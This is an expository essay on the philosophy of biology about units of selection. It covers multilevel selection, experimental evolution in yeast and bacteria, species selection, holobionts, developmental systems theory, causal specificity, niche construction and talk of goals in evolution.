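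### Counting members and counting groups

In 1988 Damuth and Heisler distinguished two kinds of multilevel selection by their definitions of a group's fitness. In the first, fitness is the number of offspring the group's members leave. In the second, it is the number of new groups the group produces. The two counts can disagree, because one cluster of cells may leave more cells than another but fewer new clusters. Okasha later used the distinction to divide evolutionary transitions into stages.

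| | Descendant cells | Offspring clusters | Cells in each offspring cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 400 | 4 | 100 |
| Cluster B | 300 | 30 | 10 |

Cluster A is fitter by the first count and cluster B by the second. If clusters fell apart in every generation and their cells regrouped at random, no cluster would have offspring clusters, so only the first count would make sense. Biologists use the second count for deer. A large deer has more cells than a small one, but it is fitter only if it leaves more fawns.

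On Okasha's account, a transition begins with selection based on how many offspring a group's members have. Cooperation can spread at this stage because belonging to a group affects that number. Later, the groups begin to produce new groups, and selection depends on how many they produce. While all groups are the same size, the two counts agree, since a cluster that leaves twice as many clusters also leaves twice as many cells. The counts differ once some cells stop reproducing and do other work. Most of a deer's nerve cells never divide again, so they would be failures by the first count, but the deer could not breed without them.

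The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes only the members as interactors in the first kind of selection, and both members and groups as interactors in the second. This seems too strict. Lloyd recommends finding interactors by contextual analysis, which counts members' offspring and can show that a group's character affects how many they have before the group has any offspring of its own. The change from one kind of selection to the other is better understood as the group becoming a reproducer.

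### What holds the parts together

Dawkins's single-cell bottleneck reduces conflict inside a body because it makes the cells genetically alike at the start. But cells mutate as the body grows, and some can still multiply at the body's expense, as in cancer.

Most animals also have a separate germ line, a set of cells put aside early in life to make eggs or sperm. A mutant liver cell may outgrow its neighbours, but the animal's offspring won't inherit the mutation. A germ line can also reduce the number of cell divisions between generations, which gives selfish parts less time to spread. The number of divisions also affects the rate of ordinary mutations. Frank notes that males seem to have a higher mutation rate than females in several animals, probably because the male germ line replicates more times.

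Policing, in which members of a group stop each other from reproducing, works differently. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, and other workers eat most of these. Relatedness helps explain why. If n males have fathered equal shares of the colony, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

1/8 + 1/(4n).

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. If the queen mated with one male, the worker is more closely related to another worker's sons, at 3/8. If the queen mated with ten, which is realistic for honeybees, that figure falls to 0.15, so replacing another worker's son with a brother helps spread her genes. She is still more closely related to her own sons, at 1/2, so each worker can gain both from laying eggs and from eating other workers' eggs.

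Some of these mechanisms look like adaptations of the group, so they can't all have existed before selection between groups began. Experiments with yeast suggest how one of them could have arisen first.

### Snowflake yeast

When baker's yeast divides, the daughter cell normally separates from its mother. William Ratcliff's group works with yeast that lacks the gene *ACE2*, so its cells stay attached and grow into a branching cluster shaped like a snowflake. As the cluster becomes crowded, branches snap off and grow into new clusters. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that each new cluster passes through a single-cell bottleneck, because every cell in a broken branch descends from the one at its base. A mutation that arises in one cell therefore soon produces clusters in which every cell carries it. The bottleneck results from the cluster's geometry and did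 not have to evolve as a defence against cheats.

In the group's long-term experiment, the yeast grows in liquid for a day and the researchers then let it settle. The clusters that sink fastest start the next day's culture, which favours large clusters as well as fast growth. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reported on ten populations after 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. Five had no working mitochondria and so did not use oxygen. Within 600 days their clusters were about 20,000 times larger and visible to the naked eye. In the five populations that could use oxygen, clusters became only about six times larger, because oxygen does not reach far into a large cluster.

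The largest clusters also had to be built differently. According to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, they had less crowded cells, stronger bonds between mother and daughter cells, and entangled branches, so breaking a cluster meant breaking many bonds instead of one. They were about 10,000 times tougher than their ancestor. Yeast that forms clumps by sticking to other cells seems to reach a large size much more easily, because its cells only need to become stickier. But these clumps can contain unrelated cells, which increases the potential for conflict.

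In all ten populations, cells with four sets of chromosomes had replaced cells with two by day 100. The doubled genome made cells larger and longer, which made larger clusters. To test whether this explained its spread, Tong and colleagues built yeast with four sets and mixed it with yeast that had two. Under selection for fast sinking, the share with four sets rose from 53 to 82 per cent in three days. They also took yeast from day 1,000 and grew it for 70 days on a solid surface, where small clusters do better. Of 40 populations, 22 lost chromosomes, and nine of these returned to about the ancestral genome size. These losses are good evidence that selection for large clusters had maintained the extra chromosomes.

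A snowflake cluster is an interactor, because it sinks as a whole, and it reproduces when a branch breaks off. Its entangled branches are arguably the cluster's own adaptation in the engineering sense, since selection built them up over hundreds of days and a single cell can't have them. But the transition is far from complete. The clusters have no separate germ line and no division of labour, and the researchers chose to select for size.

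Single cells do not always disappear when clusters evolve. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* applied the same kind of selection to another yeast species. Clusters evolved in all ten populations within ten rounds, but single-celled free riders persisted beside them. Clusters can also spread for reasons that have little to do with clustering. In yeast with a particular defect in cell division control, a snowflake strain outcompeted a single-celled one when researchers repeatedly grew and diluted a mixture of the two. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* suggests that multicellularity may sometimes begin this way, as a side effect of selection for something else. Groups could then exist before any selection for living in groups, and their traits could become adaptations later.

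### Bacteria that had to keep changing

Paul Rainey's group imposed selection on lineages instead of clusters. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One form of it makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of a liquid, while another makes no cellulose and lives among the mat-builders. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey required each lineage to switch repeatedly between these forms by mutation. A mat-building lineage had six days to produce a colony of the other form, and one such colony then had three days to produce mat-builders again. If a lineage failed, it went extinct and a randomly chosen survivor replaced it.

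The experiment lasted about three years and began with four sets of eight lineages. One set died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the winning lineages had lost genes for repairing DNA, which raised mutation rates across the genome about 300-fold in one set and 350-fold in the other. The fourth set completed 80 switches and evolved a more precise solution, in which seven letters of DNA near the start of a regulatory gene became prone to duplication. An extra copy disabled the gene and losing that copy restored it, so the bacteria could change form and back again. With more copies, such mutations became more frequent, up to about 10,000 times the original rate at this one place.

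After lineages began to use the repeat, extinctions at switches fell from 26 to 10 per cent. In a harsher follow-up, 32 lineages, each with one extra copy of the repeat, had to switch every day in much smaller populations. All the lineages that made the first switch by losing the extra copy died at the second. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average.

Selection cannot respond to future conditions, yet it favoured bacteria that were good at making their next change. Barnett and colleagues explain this by selection at two levels. Within a tube, each mutation spread because it suited the cell's present conditions. But there were many ways to make the same switch, and some left the lineage better able to switch back. Lineages that had switched in those ways replaced the others. If survivors had not been allowed to replace extinct lineages, all four sets would have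 died out early.

The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* says the experiment proves that the ability to evolve can itself evolve and is not just a by-product. The experiment does show that selection can produce this ability, but how often this happens in nature is less certain, because the researchers strictly enforced the deaths and replacements and call their own regime contrived. They expect similar conditions among disease-causing bacteria, which repeatedly face a host's immune system and often have repeats of this kind.

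The lineage was an interactor here, since it survived or died as a whole. The repeat seems to be the lineage's adaptation, because only something that has to switch again benefits from the ability to do so. The repeat did spread by being copied, as a supporter of the gene as the unit of selection could point out. But its length kept changing, so neither the working nor the disabled version of the gene lasted long, although a stretch of DNA that could easily turn one into the other did.

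### Species

In 1953 J. M. Thoday suggested that, in nature, lineages able to respond to environmental stress would outlast the rest. Species selection is this kind of process, with species as the lineages.

Suppose that, in each million years, a snail species with a wide range has a 20 per cent chance of dying out and a 30 per cent chance of splitting in two. A species with a narrow range has the same chance of splitting but a 40 per cent chance of dying out. After one million years, there will be on average 1.1 wide-range species for each one at the start, and 0.9 narrow-range species for each one at the start. If daughter species inherit the type of range, and there are equal numbers of each type at first, about 88 per cent of species will have wide ranges after ten million years.

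This could happen even if the snails that stayed close to home left more young within every species, as long as ranges did not shrink too quickly as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Todd Grantham argued in 1995 that species selection is not reducible to selection among organisms, because it can oppose it in this way. This seems right, although the outcome depends on the relative speeds of the two processes. In ten million years there are only ten rounds of selection among the snail species, but perhaps ten million generations of snails.

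For the same reason, species are unlikely to own complex adaptations. Ten rounds of selection are enough to make an existing kind of range common, but hardly enough to build a new design out of many small changes. Niles Eldredge objected that the frequency of a trait among a species' members is not a convincing adaptation of the species. This is a good objection to calling the species an owner, but not to calling it an interactor. Species also reproduce, in the broad sense that a daughter species forms from members of its parent and tends to resemble it. They are not replicators in Dawkins's sense, because their gene pools change continually, and nobody seems to defend them as long-run beneficiaries.

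### Hosts and their microbes

A holobiont is a host, such as an animal or plant, together with the microbes that live in or on it. Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg claimed in 2008 that holobionts are units of selection, but did not make clear in what role. The Hawaiian bobtail squid has luminous bacteria in an organ on its underside, and their light hides its silhouette from predators below. A predator catches or misses the squid and its bacteria together, so the combination can be an interactor, just as a deer can.

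It is harder to say whether the combination reproduces. Young squid pick up their bacteria from the sea, not from their parents. We can ask how long a partnership lasts, as we did for a stretch of DNA. If each young host had a 90 per cent chance of getting a strain from its parent, the strain would stay with that line of hosts for ten generations on average. If every host takes its bacteria from the sea, the partnership breaks up in each generation, as a deer's genotype does. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts the squid and the bacteria as separate units of selection, but does not count the combination as one.

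Other critics of holobionts argue that when partners are not passed on together, their interests conflict, and cheats can benefit from the partnership without contributing to it. Lloyd and Wade replied in 2019 that these critics were applying a standard suited to major transitions, in which selection among the parts has to be almost completely suppressed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lloyd cites models in which cooperation between species evolves without strict inheritance from parents, and such inheritance may evolve later. She also cites a 2015 survey of the best-known supposed cheats in partnerships between species, in which Jones and colleagues found very little evidence from fitness measurements that any of them met the definition of a cheat.

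Lloyd and Wade's reply answers the claim that holobionts can't be interactors. It is less persuasive about adaptations, because the squid's organ could have evolved through selection on squid, and the bacteria's ability to live there through selection on bacteria. To show that the combination has an adaptation of its own, biologists would need evidence that selection had shaped the partners' traits together. Some combinations may meet this standard, but in others, which Javier Suárez and Adrian Stencel call demibionts, only one partner has adapted to the other. If the partners regularly separate, the long-run beneficiaries are each partner's genes, not the holobiont.

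### A song with changing singers

Ford Doolittle, who had co-written one of the 1980 papers on selfish DNA, proposed a way around the problem of inheritance in a 2017 paper with Austin Booth. Different people have different species of gut bacteria, but the bacteria often carry out similar chemical reactions. Doolittle and Booth suggested that selection might favour the pattern of interaction, which different microbes can perform at different times. They compared it to a song that outlasts its singers. On their view, the holobiont is the interactor and the pattern is the replicator.

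Lloyd points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this account uses the same roles that Doolittle and Booth say they do not favour as a way to understand selection. She objects more strongly to a 2021 paper in which Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen looked for the replicators "responsible" for the spread and extinction of whole communities. A pattern can't face drought or disease by itself, so an interactor has to perform it and survive or fail. She made the same objection to the pluralists who left interactors out of gene-level models.

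A pattern could be a beneficiary, since it may last much longer than any of its performers. It is a replicator only if it recurs by being copied, and some things, such as thumbs, recur reliably without being copied. Gut bacteria, for example, might carry out the same reactions in every generation only because the same food is there to digest. For the pattern to be copied, a change in how one community performs it would have to reappear in the communities that come from it. Researchers could test for this by altering the reactions in some communities, letting each found new communities made up of different species, and checking whether the alteration persisted. Without that kind of inheritance, selection could preserve a process that already worked but could not improve it step by step, so the process could not have an adaptation in the engineering sense.

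## Developmental systems and environments as units

Supporters of developmental systems theory think that heredity depends on DNA and on recurring conditions, such as the food that reaches gut bacteria. On their view, a fawn resembles its mother because it starts with similar genes in a similar egg, then grows in a similar womb and on similar ground. They think the whole life cycle that these things rebuild is what evolves.

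The theory began as a criticism of the idea that genes contain a program for the organism. Dawkins expressed that idea in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He described willow seeds drifting through the air, wrote that it was "raining instructions", and insisted that he meant this literally. The fluff around each seed is mostly cellulose and greatly outweighs the DNA, but Dawkins thought the DNA was what mattered.

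Susan Oyama had attacked this way of thinking a year earlier in *The Ontogeny of Information*. She argued that the information for building an organism arises only during development, as genes, cells and surroundings affect one another, so it is no more in the genes than in the cells or surroundings.

### What recurs besides genes

A cell cannot make a membrane from DNA alone. New membrane forms by the growth of old membrane, so every membrane in a deer descends from those in its mother's egg. Some cell structures can pass on changes in this way. *Paramecium* is a single-celled creature covered in rows of tiny hairs. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn described cells in which some rows faced backwards. The cells' descendants kept the reversed rows for hundreds of generations, although their genes had not changed.

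Other resources are easy to overlook because they are almost always there. Newly hatched mallard ducklings prefer the call of a mallard hen to that of a chicken, even if they have never heard either. Although this preference seems to come from the genes alone, it depends partly on the ducklings hearing their own peeping before they hatch. Gilbert Gottlieb found that they lost the preference if he silenced them in the egg and kept them apart from other ducklings.

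In 1994, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray turned these ideas into an account of evolution in which the unit that evolves is the developmental system. This system includes genes, the contents of the egg, microbes that live in the body, nests, learned songs and habitats. They limited it to resources that help produce traits with an evolutionary explanation, so that it would not include everything. A deer's legs have such an explanation, but a scar on one of them does not, so the thorn that caused the scar is not part of the system.

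Griffiths and Gray also said that the basic unit was the life cycle itself, a point Griffiths and Stotz emphasise in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*. A list of everything in and around an egg would leave out the order in which things happen. According to *Developmental Systems Theory*, organism and environment interact at each stage to construct the life cycle.

A life cycle may count as a reproducer, since one life cycle gives rise to another. Some supporters also call it a replicator. A deer's life cycle does not meet Williams's standard for a replicator, because sex breaks up its combination of genes in every generation. But it does not need to meet that standard if Godfrey-Smith is right that selection requires only that offspring resemble their parents.

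### The parity argument

The main argument for the theory starts from the fact that genes build nothing alone. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every trait develops from genes together with other causes.
2. Some of these other causes recur in each generation as reliably as genes do.
3. Differences in some of them change how organisms develop and can reappear in descendants, as differences between alleles can.
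4. Every property that biologists have proposed as the special mark of genes either belongs to some of the other causes too or does not literally belong to genes.
5. So there is no principled division with genes on one side and all other causes of development on the other.

Philosophers call the conclusion causal parity. Its supporters reject a ranking that puts genes first in every case, but they accept that some causes matter more than others in a particular case. If a gardener grows seeds from many willows in one greenhouse, for example, most of the differences in height may be genetic. If she plants cuttings from a single tree in different soils, the soil probably explains most of the differences.

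Nobody in the debate denies the first premise, and the examples above support the next two. The fourth is the most vulnerable, because it generalises from the failure of past proposals. A property that all genes had and nothing else did would refute it, and even one that genes had to a much greater degree than anything else did would make parity less interesting.

One also needs a further argument to get from parity between genes and other developmental resources to the life cycle as the unit of selection. A deer's alleles and the ground where it grows up can vary independently and reach its fawns by different routes. If both are inherited, one could conclude instead that there are several kinds of replicator, each of which selection can favour separately.

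In 1996, Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison counted as replicators all the resources whose biological function is to keep offspring similar to their parents. A learned song or a burrow that generations of animals reuse can qualify, but gravity cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the choice between their view and Dawkins's as one between selfish burrows and selfish genes for burrowing, and says that any case described in one way can also be described in the other.

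Treating every inherited environment as an extended phenotype seems to go too far. Suppose that two families of animals have the same alleles, but one inherited a burrow with a second exit because an ancestor dug into an old tunnel by chance. If the second exit helps that family escape from predators, the difference in survival comes from the burrows and not from a difference between alleles, which Dawkins requires for an extended phenotype.

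### Alligators and the meaning of "gene for"

Dawkins never claimed that genes alone build bodies. He replied to Midgley that a gene for a trait is simply a gene that makes a difference to it, which also answers the charge that he ignored everything else in development. But other causes can make a difference to the trait in the same sense.

An alligator's sex depends on the temperature of its egg. Nearly all hatchlings are female at about 30 degrees Celsius, and nearly all are male at about 33. Developing as either sex requires many genes, but temperature makes the difference between a brother and a sister. If a gene counts as "a gene for reading" because differences in it cause differences in reading, then about 33 degrees counts as a temperature for being male.

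In 2007 the philosopher Kenneth Waters, who had also defended the gene's-eye account of selection, distinguished more carefully between causes that could make a difference and those that actually do in a given population. An actual difference maker varies within the population, and its variation explains the variation in the effect. When geneticists cross flies that differ in eye colour in a uniform laboratory, the actual difference maker is an allele. When alligators from the same clutch differ in sex, it is the temperature of the eggs. This distinction explains why geneticists talk about genes so much, but it gives genes no special status outside the cases where they vary.

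Waters therefore added another condition, which James Woodward developed in 2010 under the name "causal specificity". A cause is specific if it has many possible states and most of them lead to different states of the effect. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* compares a dimmer, which can set a lamp to many levels of brightness, with a switch, which can only turn it on or off. Changing the sequence of a gene can produce a vast number of different proteins. Removing the enzyme that reads the gene stops production, so the enzyme is more like the switch.

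### Specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, found a way to put numbers on this. They used entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If n outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, so four such outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is the amount by which setting C reduces the uncertainty about E:

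I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

H(E) is the entropy of the effect before the value of C is known, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average entropy that remains once it is known. The hat over C means that somebody sets its value rather than observing it.

Suppose a gene has four equally common versions, each leading to a different protein, and the cell needs an enzyme to read the gene. If every cell has the enzyme, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the protein. Setting the version removes all of this uncertainty, so the gene has 2 bits of specificity. The enzyme has none, because setting it to "present" leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

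If only half of the cells have the enzyme, half produce no protein and an eighth produce each of the four proteins. The entropy of these five outcomes is again 2 bits. Setting the gene's version now leaves 1 bit, because the cell may or may not have the enzyme. Setting the enzyme leaves 2 bits if it is present and none if it is absent, an average of 1 bit, so the two causes are equally specific.

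| Versions of the gene | Cells with the enzyme | Specificity of the gene | Specificity of the enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all | 2.0 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | half | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |
| 1 | half | 0 | 1.0 bit |
| 1,024 | half | 5.0 bits | 1.0 bit |

The chemistry is the same in every row and only the variation differs, so Griffiths and colleagues hold that specificity is not well defined until one has chosen a probability for each state of the cause. But whatever the probabilities, an enzyme that is only present or absent can never have more than 1 bit of specificity, while a gene can have more as the number of its versions grows.

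Some causes outside the DNA are much less like switches. Before a cell makes a protein, it may cut up the RNA copy of the gene and join some of the pieces, a process called splicing. The pieces of *Dscam*, a gene that helps nerve cells in fruit flies tell one another apart, can be joined in 38,016 ways. Weber reports that Griffiths and colleagues calculated a specificity of 15.2 bits for splicing in a fly's brain and zero for DNA, since all the nerve cells had the same DNA. For about 100 related vertebrate genes with some 150 splicing variants each, the figures were 7.2 bits for splicing and 6.6 for DNA.

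Weber objects that these calculations treat every variant as equally common, which is unlikely, and that the results depend too much on the population. He would count all the variation that is reasonably likely to arise naturally and that would leave the rest of the organism working. Splicing, he argues, has no further variation of this kind. The splicing machinery recognises certain signals in the RNA. If a mutation made it recognise different signals, the same RNA would usually contain none of them, and splicing would stop.

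DNA could provide more bits than splicing if we count possible mutations. The *Dscam* protein is about 2,000 amino acids long, so roughly 6,000 letters of DNA specify it. Changing one letter can give 18,000 sequences, and changing two gives about 160 million. Even if only one in a thousand of these produced a distinct protein that worked, and all of those were equally likely, DNA would have about 17 bits, compared with 15.2 for splicing. With three changes, DNA would have far more bits than splicing.

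But those changes take generations to appear, whereas a fly uses thousands of splicing variants within its lifetime. Griffiths and colleagues had said that a fair comparison must account for timescales. Splicing is the more specific cause when explaining why two nerve cells in a fly differ, while DNA is more specific when explaining how proteins came to differ among flies, beetles and mice.

This weakens the fourth premise of the parity argument without refuting it. DNA determines proteins far more precisely than temperature or most enzymes do, which gives biologists a good reason to treat it differently. But splicing shares this property to some extent, so it is not unique to genes. The measurements also concern only the sequence of proteins, and do not show that DNA controls the length of a deer's legs or the way it raises its young as precisely.

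### Inheritance without changes in DNA

Splicing differences arise anew in each fly, so they could not accumulate over generations, however specific they were. An alternative to the gene in evolution must have variants that offspring inherit. Some chemical marks on DNA meet this condition, and one of the most common is methylation, the attachment of a small chemical group to a DNA letter. Methylation can silence a gene without changing its sequence.

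In the 1740s Carl Linnaeus described a form of toadflax whose flowers were symmetrical all the way round, while those of the ordinary plant have a distinct top and bottom. In 1999 Pilar Cubas, Coral Vincent and Enrico Coen found that a gene involved in flower shape was heavily methylated and silent in such plants. The methylation was heritable, but plants sometimes lost some of it as they grew, and their flowers then became more like the normal ones.

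Better figures for stability come from thale cress, a small weed widely used in genetics. Adriaan van der Graaf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a methylated site of the most stable kind loses its mark with a probability of about 0.00063 per generation, while an unmarked site gains one with a probability of about 0.00026. Such a mark therefore lasts about 1,600 generations on average. A given letter of the plant's DNA mutates about seven times in a billion generations, so these marks disappear about 90,000 times as fast as letters change.

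These marks are still lost slowly enough for selection to act on them. If a mark gave a plant a 1 per cent advantage, the advantage would be about 16 times the mark's rate of loss, which would satisfy Williams's definition of an evolutionary gene. Van der Graaf and colleagues thought that such marks could sustain a long-term response to selection. However, these rates are for single sites in laboratory plants, and silencing a gene may require methylation at many sites. The case is also much weaker in mammals, which erase most of their methylation between generations.

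Learned songs are another form of inheritance. Young swamp sparrows learn their songs from adults, and Robert Lachlan, Oliver Ratmann and Stephen Nowicki analysed the repertoires of 615 males in 2018. By comparing syllable frequencies with computer simulations, they estimated that birds mislearn a syllable only 1.85 per cent of the time, or about once in every 54 learnings. Yet they estimated that many syllable types could persist for more than 500 years, because young birds tend to favour types that are already common.

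A syllable can therefore outlast most of the lines of copies that preserve it. Selection on a syllable could still work, but by Williams's standard the syllable's advantage would have to be several times 1.85 per cent. The tendency to copy common syllables also makes it hard for a better variant to spread while it is rare. A tradition can be very stable yet improve very little, so song is a good example of inheritance for developmental systems theory, but not of cumulative adaptation.

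Human technology provides examples of cumulative improvement, since people can add to the tools and methods they inherited. Such examples are harder to find outside human culture.

### Niche construction

Organisms can also affect later generations by changing the place where they live. In 1983 Lewontin complained that biologists treated the environment as something that changed by itself and presented organisms with problems to solve. He wrote the usual view as a pair of equations, in which O is the organism and E the environment:

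dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E).

The organism's evolution depends on its present form and on the environment, but the environment's changes depend only on the environment. Lewontin replaced the second equation with

dE/dt = g(O, E),

so that each affects the other. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman later built a research programme on this idea, which they called niche construction. The early paper *Niche Construction* listed nests, burrows, paths, webs, dams and even choices of habitat among its examples. It also recalled that Darwin had described how earthworms alter the soil.

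Earthworms have become a favourite case. They produce a lot of dilute urine, which should put them at risk of drying out on land. Niche Construction's *Multiple routes to adaptation*, an essay on the advocates' website, explains that they survive by working the soil in ways that help them draw in water. It argues that the worms suit the soil largely because they changed it, not because selection gave them the body of a typical land animal. Williams had taken the opposite view in 1992, writing that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa" (quoted in Laland and Sterelny, 2006).

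One generation's effect on the soil can last into the next, which Odling-Smee and his colleagues call ecological inheritance. Suppose that soil loses a tenth of its improved structure each generation, and that each generation of worms adds just enough to offset that loss in fully improved soil. Worms starting on untouched ground would take 22 generations to bring it 90 per cent of the way to the fully improved state. If they then stopped, nearly half of the improvement would remain seven generations later. In the group's mathematical models, such delays can keep a population evolving in one direction for some time after the original selection has stopped.

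Dawkins answered in 2004 that the term "niche construction" conflated two kinds of effect. A beaver's dam passes his test for an extended phenotype, because better dams help the alleles that produce them. He preferred to call effects that fail the test "niche changing". For instance, seabird droppings can turn an island's shrubs into grassland, but that would not make the droppings an adaptation for growing grass.

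His test is right for deciding whether a dam is an adaptation, and the worms show why it is needed. An allele that made a worm work the soil a little more would also make it use more energy. If every worm in the field benefited equally, the allele would face the same problem as altruism in groups, except that the worms that benefit may not have been born yet.

But the test does not cover everything that niche construction is meant to explain. The lake behind a beaver's dam affects selection on the beaver's fur, teeth and lungs, and on every other species in the water. People who kept cattle made milk a regular food, and alleles for digesting it in adulthood then spread among many of their descendants. Dairying did not have to be an adaptation of any particular allele to have this effect. Explaining what produced the dam or dairying does not settle how it affected selection, or the reverse.

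Some critics think the category of niche construction is too broad to be useful, because almost everything an organism does alters something. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005) replied to three philosophers on this subject in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*. The definition is broad partly because small effects can add up. In one desert, snails that eat lichens inside rocks produce soil that supports the local ecosystem. That is a good reason to look for such effects, but a definition that covers both snails and beavers gives no way to tell which matters more.

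### Can an environment be selected?

A changed environment can cause selection without being selected itself. A beaver's lake affects which beavers survive, but it does not normally produce other lakes that inherit its depth or shape. The reused burrows come closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions, if animals that leave home dig new burrows like the ones where they grew up. Most other cases don't meet the conditions, because the environments do not form a population with parents and offspring.

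Experimenters have applied artificial selection to environments. In 2000 William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias added a little living soil to pots of sterilised soil and grew thale cress in them. In one line, they started each new round of pots with soil from the pots that had grown the heaviest plants, and in the other they used soil from the pots with the lightest. All the seeds came from the same stock, so any lasting change had to come from the soil. The plants' weights fluctuated widely from round to round, but the two lines diverged.

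Kevin Panke-Buisse and colleagues did something similar in 2015, choosing soils by whether the plants in them flowered early or late. After ten rounds, they added the soils to pots with other strains of the plant, which also tended to flower earlier or later depending on the soil. The difference therefore passed with the soil and did not depend on one kind of plant.

Whole soils therefore met the conditions for selection in these experiments. The pots varied, the researchers used only some of them to start new pots, and the new pots resembled the old ones. The soil in a pot was an interactor because it succeeded or failed as a whole, and arguably a reproducer because part of it went into the next pot. Neither role requires the thousands of kinds of microbe in the soil to have adapted to one another, so the experiments are weaker evidence that the soil as a whole had an adaptation.

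Experiments that select among whole microbial communities also need careful controls. In 2020 Jigyasa Arora and colleagues tried to make fruit flies develop faster by selecting the microbes in their food. In each of four rounds, they took the food from the fastest flies and gave it to flies from new, germ-free eggs. By the end, the flies emerged seven to twelve hours earlier, but so did flies in lines where the researchers had chosen the food at random. The microbes had presumably evolved as they passed from one batch of food to the next, and selecting among communities had no measurable additional effect.

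An ecosystem can therefore be a unit of selection in the sense of being an interactor, but how much selection among ecosystems achieves depends on how well their traits pass to their successors. Laboratory researchers make sure that each pot descends from one or a few earlier pots, whereas in a field, microbes constantly move between patches of soil, so it is hard to say where one soil ends or which others it came from.

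### The extended evolutionary synthesis

Supporters of these ideas have combined them in a proposal for an "extended evolutionary synthesis". The original synthesis, which biologists worked out between the 1920s and the 1940s, joined Darwin's theory to genetics and mostly left development aside. The extension would give a central place to niche construction, inheritance outside DNA, and the ways development makes some variations more likely than others. It would also stress plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different bodies or behaviour in different conditions.

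Plasticity matters because a new trait may appear before any allele for it spreads. If a population moves somewhere colder, many animals may grow thicker coats in response, and alleles that make this response more reliable may spread afterwards. Mary Jane West-Eberhard described genes in such cases as "followers rather than leaders". Biologists can test this by checking whether animals of the ancestral type also grow thicker coats in the cold. If they do, the response probably came before those alleles spread, although earlier selection may have built the ability to respond.

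In 2014 *Nature* asked two groups of biologists whether evolutionary theory needed a rethink. Laland and his colleagues answered that it did, urgently. Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and others replied that all was well, because biologists already studied these processes within the existing theory, and that anyone who wanted to give them more weight should produce better evidence of their importance. Several of the advocates have kept developing their case, including in the book *Evolution Evolving* (2024), but they have not persuaded most of their critics that the theory needs a new framework.

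*Niche construction* (2017), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, calls niche construction a buzzword for an idea that has been around for years under other names. Beavers and their dams are indeed an old subject. The objection matters less if the synthesis is only a change of emphasis, and some descriptions of it are modest. The discussion between Burghardt and Laland in *Deconstructing niche construction* presents the synthesis as bringing out what several existing fields have in common in their thinking about development.

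A deeper disagreement is about what selection explains. Uller and Helantera (2017) point out that the two sides use the same concepts to describe evolution differently. Advocates of niche construction use them to include how organisms work in the explanation of how they evolve. In the usual genetic description, how organisms work is a product of selection, and selection remains the only explanation of why organisms suit their environments. Uller and Helantera trace this difference to assumptions about whether the processes that produce variation, differences in fitness and inheritance can be treated as independent.

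Treating organism and environment separately does little harm in the case of peppered moths, since the moths' colour did not blacken the trees or change how their young developed. It may leave out a good deal in the case of earthworms, whose burrowing changes the soil in which their young grow, the traits that help them survive there, and the condition of the soil that later generations inherit. Geneticists can add these effects to a model of allele frequencies, and some have. The model would then include the worms' effects on the soil among its causes, so "selection alone fitted worms to soil" would no longer summarise it accurately.

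## What, if anything, is the agent or goal of evolution

Biologists often say that an earthworm works the soil in order to stay moist, or that swallows fly south because they want to escape the cold, while physicists don't say that a stone falls in order to reach the ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* reports that Ernst Mayr thought such language remained controversial partly because it seems to make future results cause present events. Natural selection removes this difficulty. If earlier worms that worked the soil stayed moist and left more young, those past effects explain why worms work the soil now, and "in order to" is short for that history.

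Some biological processes also have goals in a sense that doesn't depend on history. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who called a process goal-directed if it can reach the same endpoint by different routes and compensates for disturbances along the way. The human body, for example, keeps the water content of the blood near 90 per cent. Nagel also excluded results that follow from simple physical laws, so that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would not count.

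Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) is about a third way of speaking, which treats living things as if they were people with aims. According to Robert Wilson's review of the same title, Okasha separates two habits. In the first, biologists treat something that has evolved as an agent and its traits as means to its ends, so that a cactus "wants" to survive and uses its spines to keep animals from eating it. In the second, they treat natural selection itself as the agent, a "Mother Nature" who compares the available designs and picks the best. Okasha thinks the first habit is often justified, while the second tends to cause confusion.

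### Unity of purpose

A trait can have a function without the organism having a goal. A stag's antlers have a function, but only the stag itself could try to achieve something. Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, normally the organism's fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose.

Meiotic drive violates the condition because a driving gene can spread by destroying its carrier's sperm. Parasites can violate it too. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the fluke to complete its life cycle. The ant's other behaviour helps it survive, so a biologist who explained all of the ant's behaviour by one goal would misunderstand the climbing.

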